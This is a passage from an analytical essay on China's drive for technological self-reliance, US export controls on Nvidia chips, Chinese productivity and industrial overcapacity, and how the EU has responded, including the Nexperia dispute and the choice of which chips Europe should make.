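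Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s than their government let them have. If "no other choice" means that no Chinese chip is as good, Beijing did not follow the rule. Its behaviour better fits another part of the 2023 account, in which the party-state protects the home market once a Chinese product works, even if the foreign one is better. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives a similar explanation in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), saying that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones.

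So China still imports what it needs, but the party-state decides what counts as a need, and it is stricter than the companies that need the chips. It could be strict partly because those companies could still use American chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November Washington issued rules to stop that, barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. If the rules work, keeping the H200 out will hurt China more.

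### AI

China's record in AI looks better than its record in chips. In 2025, Rhodium Group wrote of China's "leadership in artificial intelligence", although AI was not one of the ten industries of Made in China 2025. It also found that Chinese companies still lagged significantly in advanced chips. "Leadership" may overstate China's position in AI, since the American critics of the H200 sales wanted to preserve a US lead, according to Technopolis News.

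China's progress in AI is weaker evidence of self-reliance than it seems. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which Washington bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thought companies may have done this training in data centres outside China. The article does not give its evidence, and "every" is a strong claim. But if the report is even mostly right, Chinese AI still looks like the house of cards that Zenglein and Holzmann described in 2019, with excellent applications built on foreign chips.

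### Where did the productivity go?

The commission estimates that China's state-led investment in chips had passed 150 billion dollars by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chipmaking in its CHIPS Act of 2022. Zenglein and Gunter focused more on a less visible problem, arguing in 2023 that China was becoming much more innovative without becoming more productive.

They measured this with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Economists usually calculate its growth like this:

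productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose a country's output grows by 6 percent in a year, its capital by 9 percent and its labour not at all, and half of all income goes to capital. Capital then accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the growth, and productivity for the remaining 1.5. Better technology normally raises productivity's contribution, because the same workers and machines can produce more.

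Zenglein and Gunter observed that productivity had "trended downward" in China. They argued that this was because much of the innovation had gone into replacing imports. If a robot maker switches from a Japanese component to an equally good Chinese one, it makes no more robots than before, while the Chinese supplier has used engineers and capital that could have produced something else. They wrote that productivity would probably have risen if China had concentrated on what it did best and accepted some dependence on others.

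The reasoning is plausible, but Zenglein and Gunter's data cannot confirm it. The productivity series, from the universities of Groningen and California, Davis, runs from 2000 to 2019 and so ends before the whole-of-nation campaign and the chip controls of 2022. Zenglein and Gunter themselves say that few private companies cared about self-reliance before 2018, so most of the slowdown in the series came before the effort that is supposed to explain it.

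Other causes fit the dates better. After the 2008 financial crisis, according to Rhodium Group, China's banking system quadrupled in size within eight years, and manufacturers got cheap loans whether or not they were productive. Such lending adds a lot of capital but little output, which by the formula above lowers productivity growth even if no one replaces an import. Zenglein and Gunter also did not estimate how productive China would have been under a different policy. They could have done so by comparing industries that were free to import with similar ones under heavy pressure to replace foreign suppliers.

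More recent evidence points to the same result, but less clearly to the same cause. Rhodium concluded in 2025 that productivity growth had stagnated over the previous decade, which includes several years of the campaign. It blames this more on waste, because local governments backed duplicate and inefficient projects. Such waste can occur even in an industry where China has no foreign products left to replace. Mischer also describes domestic productivity as stagnating, and reports that at least a fifth of industrial companies were making losses, the highest share since the early 2000s.

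The economists Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li searched the financial reports of listed Chinese firms from 2015 to 2018 for mentions of Made in China 2025. Among the firms that disclosed subsidies under the strategy, they found "little statistical evidence" of higher productivity, research spending, patenting or profits, according to the *Financial Times* article that CFO India reprinted. Few firms disclosed such subsidies, though, and a few years may be too short for research to produce results. The finding casts doubt on the subsidies but does not show whether replacing imports is to blame.

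Even a good estimate of lost productivity would not settle whether the policy was a mistake, because self-reliance is partly insurance, which can look wasteful until something goes wrong. Beijing could reasonably accept slower growth in return for being harder to cut off. Zenglein and Gunter recognise this when they describe productivity as secondary to Xi's other goals. They leave open how much growth Beijing gave up, and nobody has yet answered that question well.

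### Did the export controls slow China down?

The best evidence that US export controls slowed China comes from Huawei, which had a 5-nanometre phone chip made by TSMC in 2020 but was back at 7 nanometres in 2023, after losing TSMC as a supplier. In January 2025, He-Ling Shi of Monash University made an argument similar to Brooks and Fang's. He thought the Biden administration had been effective at keeping China from making advanced chips, and he considered Huawei's phones two to three generations behind Apple's.

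The evidence is less clear for China as a whole, because the country was behind long before the controls. It missed its 2020 chip targets two years before Washington restricted the whole industry. The commission attributes much of the lag to the difficulty of catching up with established companies that keep improving, and says only that the controls "likely further delayed" China. The lack of EUV machines, which predates the October 2022 controls, has probably held China back the most.

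Others think the controls gave China a reason to replace foreign technology faster. Mischer links the whole-of-nation effort directly to the American measures against ZTE and Huawei. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that the company found Chinese alternatives for more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards, according to Brown's case study in the 2023 report by Zenglein and Gunter. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if it could still have bought the parts.

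China made 16.6 percent of the chips it needed in 2020, and the commission expected local manufacturers to supply about 30 percent by the end of 2025. Some of that increase would have come without the controls, because Beijing had been investing heavily in chips since 2014. But the controls also led Chinese chip buyers to buy from suppliers they had previously passed over.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, long argued that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. He had an obvious interest in selling there, but Beijing's response to the H200 gives his argument some support. When Washington relaxed its ban, China did not go back to buying freely. Lifting controls may therefore not undo all their effects, although Beijing might have protected its chipmakers anyway, as it did its train makers.

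Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different products. Chinese companies have found it easiest to replace ordinary components and legacy chips, because they could already make something close. The incentive to replace foreign products has not been enough in advanced chips, because the machines that make them are so hard to build. So far the controls seem to have hurt China's advanced chipmaking more than they have helped it. A Chinese EUV machine that made chips in quantity would change that, and would be much better evidence that the controls backfired than any available now.

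## Why does he expect overcapacity, and what does it mean for Europe?

A country has overcapacity when its factories can make more than they can sell at a profit. In 2019 Zenglein and Holzmann blamed China's overcapacity on planning mistakes, which they thought the government was trying to learn from. Six years later Zenglein and five MERICS colleagues no longer saw it as a mistake. Gunter, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond overcapacity*, called it "a feature, not a bug" of Xi's economic policy. (The other authors were François Chimits, Antonia Hmaidi and Abigaël Vasselier.)

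### Why China builds too much

The explanation starts with China's savings rate, which Gunter and colleagues put at 34 percent, compared with 24 percent in middle- and high-income countries. Banks have to lend that money. Since Beijing cracked down on property developers and internet companies, savers have had fewer good places to put it, and they tend to follow the government's signals into manufacturing. Industrial firms received about 30 percent of medium- and long-term loans in 2024, twice their share in the previous decade, according to MERICS's 2026 comment *China's overcapacity threatens to reshuffle global industrial bases*.

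Households that save a lot also buy less. Beijing could raise their incomes, but it mostly supports producers. Factory output therefore grows faster than demand at home, and companies export the excess. Self-reliance adds to the imbalance, because China stops importing goods once it learns to make them. Its trade surplus reached a record 1.2 trillion dollars in 2025.

In most market economies, a glut ends when prices fall and the weakest companies close. Chinese local governments often keep such companies open. Beijing judges provincial leaders partly on jobs and growth, so they help loss-making companies get credit. In 2025, 24 percent of industrial firms made a loss. Provinces also copy each other. Yanmei Xie of MERICS observed in *For China, "involution" is a blessing as well as a curse* that Anhui, a largely agricultural province, imported as much chipmaking equipment in the first half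 of 2025 as Jiangsu, one of China's manufacturing centres.

Even when officials do merge companies, output can rise. The city of Shaoxing moved its textile dyers and printers into one industrial zone and then consolidated them. The city had 30 percent of the national market and expected to reach 40 percent. The party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, presented this as a model.

Gunter and colleagues call overcapacity a feature because it comes from the same policies that make China harder to cut off. A government that fears an embargo may be glad to have a half-empty factory even if it loses investors money. This follows from the priorities Zenglein and Gunter described in 2023, which put self-reliance ahead of growth. Gunter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Europe should not count on Beijing to solve the problem.

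Beijing does seem to dislike some of the results. Premier Li Qiang listed overcapacity in some industries among China's economic problems in March 2024. In 2025 Xi ordered a campaign against "involution", Chinese slang for competition that exhausts everyone and leaves no one better off. The government set minimum prices and cut capacity in solar power, and pushed electric car makers to merge. But according to the 2026 MERICS comment, profits in metals, chemicals and cars have not recovered, and the campaign does little to raise demand. Calling overcapacity a "feature" therefore goes a bit too far. It looks more like a side effect that Beijing would prefer to avoid, but not if that means giving up the policies that cause it.

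Overcapacity persists in older industries such as steel, which is stronger evidence that the Chinese system is to blame than idle factories in a new industry. Chinese makers of electrolysers, the machines that split water to produce hydrogen, used only about 14 percent of their capacity in 2023, but Gunter and colleagues note that American and European makers did about as badly. Idle factories alone do not prove that the system is at fault, because companies in a new industry often build ahead of demand, though the Chinese ones were building far more.

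In The Conference Board's May 2026 podcast *How Economic Security Is Reshaping Asia Trade*, Zenglein said the belief that joining the World Trade Organization would turn China into a liberal market economy had proved "relatively false". He said things were now moving in the opposite direction. If he is right, the conditions that produce overcapacity will not fade as China trades more.

### Are there too many legacy chips?

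The American export controls of 2022 apply to chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. As a result, much of the money that Beijing and local governments raise for chips goes into legacy ones. Gunter and colleagues thought China could end up with a shortage of the advanced chips it cannot make and a surplus of legacy ones.

The demand for self-reliance also encourages overcapacity. Chinese manufacturers have seen how sanctions hurt Huawei, and many will pay extra for a domestic supplier. Even Xiaomi, an electronics company that was not under sanctions, set up a chip fund of 1.45 billion dollars. Subsidies can also help chipmakers survive bad years. Hua Hong, which specialises in older chips, avoided bankruptcy because of subsidies it received between 2018 and 2020.

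The 2025 report cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China will have 39 percent of the world's capacity for mature chips (roughly the same as legacy chips) by 2027. TrendForce published that figure in December 2023, in a release on Business Wire. Two months earlier, it had expected China's share to rise from 29 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). The increase of six percentage points suggests that the forecast is quite uncertain. In May 2025, Liang and Li reported a lower figure in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, but only for contract manufacturing at 28 nanometres.

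A large share of capacity is overcapacity only if the factories can't sell what they make, and in 2026 they could. TrendForce (2026) found that the ten largest contract chipmakers were using nearly 90 percent of their 8-inch wafer capacity, up from about 80 percent in 2025. Companies make many older chips on these smaller silicon discs. AI servers need a lot of simple chips to manage their power supply, and TSMC and Samsung had been closing 8-inch lines. In June, TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts to Extend Mature-Node Price* (2026) predicted that prices for mature chips would keep rising in 2027.

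Gunter and colleagues named legacy chips among the industries most likely to develop overcapacity in the short term. The AI boom has at least postponed that, but a fall in AI spending could still produce a glut. The usage figure is also a worldwide average, so it could hide low usage at Chinese factories. Meanwhile, each line that TSMC or Samsung closes makes the rest of the world more dependent on the Chinese factories that stay open, so Europe could become dependent on Chinese legacy chips even without a glut.

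### How cheap chips would reach Europe

If there is a glut, Gunter and colleagues expect it to affect Europe mainly through lower world prices and imported goods that contain Chinese chips. For illustration, a car that sells for 25,000 euros might contain 1,000 legacy chips at an average price of 60 cents, or 600 euros' worth in total.

- The chips in the car cost 600 euros. If subsidies make them 30 percent cheaper, a Chinese carmaker saves 180 euros, or 0.7 percent of the car's price.
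- A European rival that earns 1,000 euros per car would lose 18 percent of its profit if it cut its own price by 180 euros to keep up.
- The rival could buy the Chinese chips instead. It would then keep its profit, but its European chip supplier would lose an order worth 600 euros.

In this example, cheap chips alone would not explain why a Chinese car is much cheaper than a European one. They would do more damage to European chipmakers than to carmakers. An EU tariff on chips would not help much, because the Chinese chips would arrive inside a car. It could even hurt a European carmaker that buys Chinese chips, since the carmaker would pay the tariff while its Chinese rival would not. The authors therefore want protection to cover goods that contain subsidised chips as well as the chips themselves. They do not explain how customs officers would determine which chips are in a car and how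 much each was subsidised.

### What happens to European companies?

Zenglein was already writing about the effects on Europe in 2019. He and Holzmann sorted foreign companies into three groups, according to what Beijing wanted from them:

- "Bargaining chips" were companies in fields that Beijing considered less important, such as restaurants and retail. Carmaking had joined this group because most of the production had already moved to China. Beijing could open these markets in trade talks and give up little.
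- "Willing tech partners" would move the most advanced parts of their production to China in return for good conditions. Consumer electronics companies had done this, and China went from assembling products to making key components.
- "Hard-to-get tech targets" kept their most valuable technology outside China. Beijing tried to attract them with market access, and Chinese buyers acquired some of them. Zenglein and Holzmann also listed headhunting, industrial espionage and cyberattacks.

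A company that gains from China's rise for years could still lose in the end. Zenglein and Holzmann described a loop in which Chinese competition lowers European companies' profits, leaving them less to spend on research. They then innovate more slowly, so Chinese companies catch up faster and compete harder. BMW, Volkswagen and PSA had also opened research centres for electric vehicles in China, which moved some of that research out of Europe.

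Zenglein and Holzmann presented the loop as a risk but did not measure it. Low profits should also hurt research at Chinese companies, and the 2026 MERICS comment lists weaker incentives to innovate among Beijing's reasons for the anti-involution campaign. The loop hurts Europe only if state support lets Chinese companies keep investing through their losses. The kind of overcapacity the 2025 report describes would make this more likely.

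Gunter and colleagues did not want Europe to treat all Chinese exports as a threat. They divided them by the harm they do:

| Effect on Europe | Share of China's exports to the EU | Examples | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The bulk | Most consumer goods and electronics | Low priority |
| Distorts competition | A modest minority | Electric cars, chemicals, some medical devices | Tariffs to offset subsidies, conditions on Chinese investment |
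| Threatens security | A small but growing minority | Steel, aluminium, green energy equipment | Protection plus support for European producers |

Goods can move from one row to another, as steel did. Europeans long saw cheap Chinese steel as harmless because it lowered costs for other manufacturers. It then drove European steelmakers out of much of the market, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, arms makers struggled to keep up with demand. This history supports the authors' case for acting early, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which cheap imports will matter.

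They placed legacy chips somewhere between the last two rows. European companies are among the leaders in these chips and sell many of them to China, so Chinese overproduction would directly harm their business. Weapons also need legacy chips, and the pandemic had shown how disruptive shortages can be. The authors therefore wanted the EU to support its own chipmakers as well as protect them.

They also proposed limiting Chinese participation in EU research programmes and the flow of critical technologies to China. For hydrogen equipment, they suggested quotas that would let in cheap Chinese machines but reserve a minority of the market for local production. They thought the EU should act alone first and then look for partners, because a larger group of countries would offer its companies a bigger market free of distortions and would be harder for Beijing to retaliate against.

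### Is "overcapacity" the right word?

Beijing usually answers that its exports simply reflect competitive advantages. Wang Kai cited demand for Chinese air conditioners, solar panels and AI components in *What is missing in the “China overcapacity” narrative?* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net. A commentary in the South China Morning Post accused the West of a double standard, since nobody called it overcapacity when Germany exported 3.17 million of the 4.15 million cars it built in a year.

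The German example is a good reply to people who define overcapacity as making more than the home market buys. Gunter and colleagues defined it by profit. By their standard, a German carmaker that exports most of its cars at a profit has no overcapacity, while Chinese solar manufacturers, who made losses in 2024 and 2025 despite record exports, clearly do. The same standard means there is no overcapacity in legacy chips while factories are busy and prices are rising.

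Research by the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, found that the growth in Chinese exports to Europe came mostly from a few sectors, such as electric vehicles and batteries. The East is Read's *Brussels Blames China. The Data Point Elsewhere* (2026) used this finding to argue against the idea of a general flood of cheap goods. *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China*, a study for the European Parliament by Mayr, Musitz and colleagues (2026), also found that the increase was concentrated, in six sectors. But it found overcapacity in most Chinese industries, with much of the excess going into warehouses. European demand and Chinese overcapacity can both contribute to the growth in exports.

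Some critics think Europe should welcome the low prices. *'Overcapacity’ talk reflects a West irked by China’s industrial rise*, published by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), argues that cheap solar panels are "part of the climate solution" and that many developing countries could not afford Western ones. The 2025 report accepts much of this, since it classes most Chinese exports as benign. MERICS's 2026 comment replies that the gain may not last, because state support lets Chinese companies outlast their competitors. The few dominant producers left would then have less reason to innovate.

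This reply is not very convincing for industries like solar, where Chinese companies compete so fiercely that they lose money. While that continues, none of them can raise prices much. The danger of relying on suppliers that Beijing could order to stop deliveries is a better reason for concern, and it does not depend on prices.

Xie agrees that China has overcapacity and that the anti-involution campaign will bring only temporary relief. But she argues that the competition that wastes money also produces very strong companies, because the survivors have learned to expand quickly, cut costs and operate on tiny profits. China makes 76 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 80 percent of its solar products, although both industries have suffered from overcapacity for years.

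Market share is an imperfect measure of strength because subsidies can raise it. Still, if Xie is even partly right, European tariffs will only partly protect European companies. Tariffs can offset subsidies, but European companies would still face rivals that are better at making the product. Social Europe's *China's Overcapacity Problem Is Europe's Problem Too*, from April 2026, similarly concludes that if Beijing's reforms succeed, Europe will face fewer but more productive and innovative Chinese companies.

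### What has the EU done?

In November 2024 the European Commission held a conference on "global non-market overcapacity", a phrase that avoided naming China, according to The Star's *Overcapacity* (2025). The EU already had extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars by then. It has since prepared stricter limits on steel, due to start on 1 July 2026, which would cut duty-free import quotas by 47 percent and double the tariff on imports above those quotas to 50 percent. Gunter and colleagues had recommended similar measures for steel.

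Pressure for stronger trade protection has grown in the EU. Chinese export volumes rose more than twice as fast as world trade in 2025, according to the Centre for European Reform (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Braces for China Shock 2.0* reports that five member states issued a joint paper in late May 2026 calling for stricter protection against unfair trade. By August the EU was considering new trade instruments, according to *From action to balancing* (Yang, Kroet and colleagues, 2026).

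The EU has not decided whether to address Chinese trade one industry at a time or as a whole. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, points out that separate investigations suit the EU's need to justify each measure, but take too long. The EU may need a broad response to negotiate seriously with Beijing, but strong measures against particular targets could escalate into a trade war. The 2025 report leans towards separate strategies for each sector, which fits its view that most Chinese exports do little harm.

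### The Nexperia dispute

In autumn 2025 a dispute over very simple chips threatened to stop European car production. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes about a quarter of the world's basic semiconductors, such as diodes and transistors, according to The Conference Board's *Dutch Government Intervenes on Nexperia, Rewriting Europe’s Geoeconomic Playbook*. The Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of important decisions at the company, arguing that bad management was putting Europe's supply at risk. Beijing responded by banning Nexperia from exporting certain components it finishes in China. Volkswagen and Volvo warned that they might have to close factories. The Dutch government suspended its order that November, after Beijing began allowing exports again.

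The Nexperia dispute supports Gunter and colleagues' claim that legacy chips matter for security. But cheap Chinese chips had nothing to do with it, and tariffs would not have prevented it. Nexperia's factories in Europe did not secure the supply either, because many of its chips still went to China for the final production steps. If the EU wants a secure supply, it has to look at every step, including those that add little value.

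After moving to Singapore, Zenglein discussed Europe's relations with China in *Should Europe and China Get Closer?*, a December 2025 Conference Board podcast with the business adviser Joerg Wuttke. In the May 2026 podcast, he spoke mostly about what companies should do and did not mention overcapacity or European chipmaking. He described a company whose strategists have planned for a crisis while its buyers are still told to minimize costs. A carmaker that depends on a single source of cheap diodes has a similar problem. Zenglein did not think every company should pay for protection, because some would price themselves out of the market before the crisis came.

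### Which chips should Europe make?

The economists Alicia García-Herrero and Pauline Weil of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, had given the EU quite different advice from that of Gunter and colleagues. In *Lessons for Europe from China’s quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022), they argued that Europe should concentrate on the most valuable part of the industry, especially chip design and research. China had spent a huge amount on factories with disappointing results and had already created overcapacity in simpler chips. If the EU subsidised the same products, it would add to the glut. They thought Europe could buy other chips from trusted partners such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

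García-Herrero and Weil mainly asked where public money would do the most for Europe's chip industry, while Gunter and colleagues asked what Europe could not do without. On the first question, the 2022 advice still makes sense, because a new European factory for ordinary chips could easily open just as the current shortage ends and then need subsidies for years.

But the Nexperia dispute showed that a shortage of parts worth a few cents each can stop cars from being built. Relying on trusted partners, as García-Herrero and Weil suggest, won't fully solve this if TSMC and Samsung keep closing older production lines. Europe has good reason to keep its existing legacy chipmakers, but that doesn't justify paying for many more. Larger chip stocks and a second site outside China for finishing chips would probably have protected carmakers better in 2025 than another European factory that sent its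 chips to China for the final steps.
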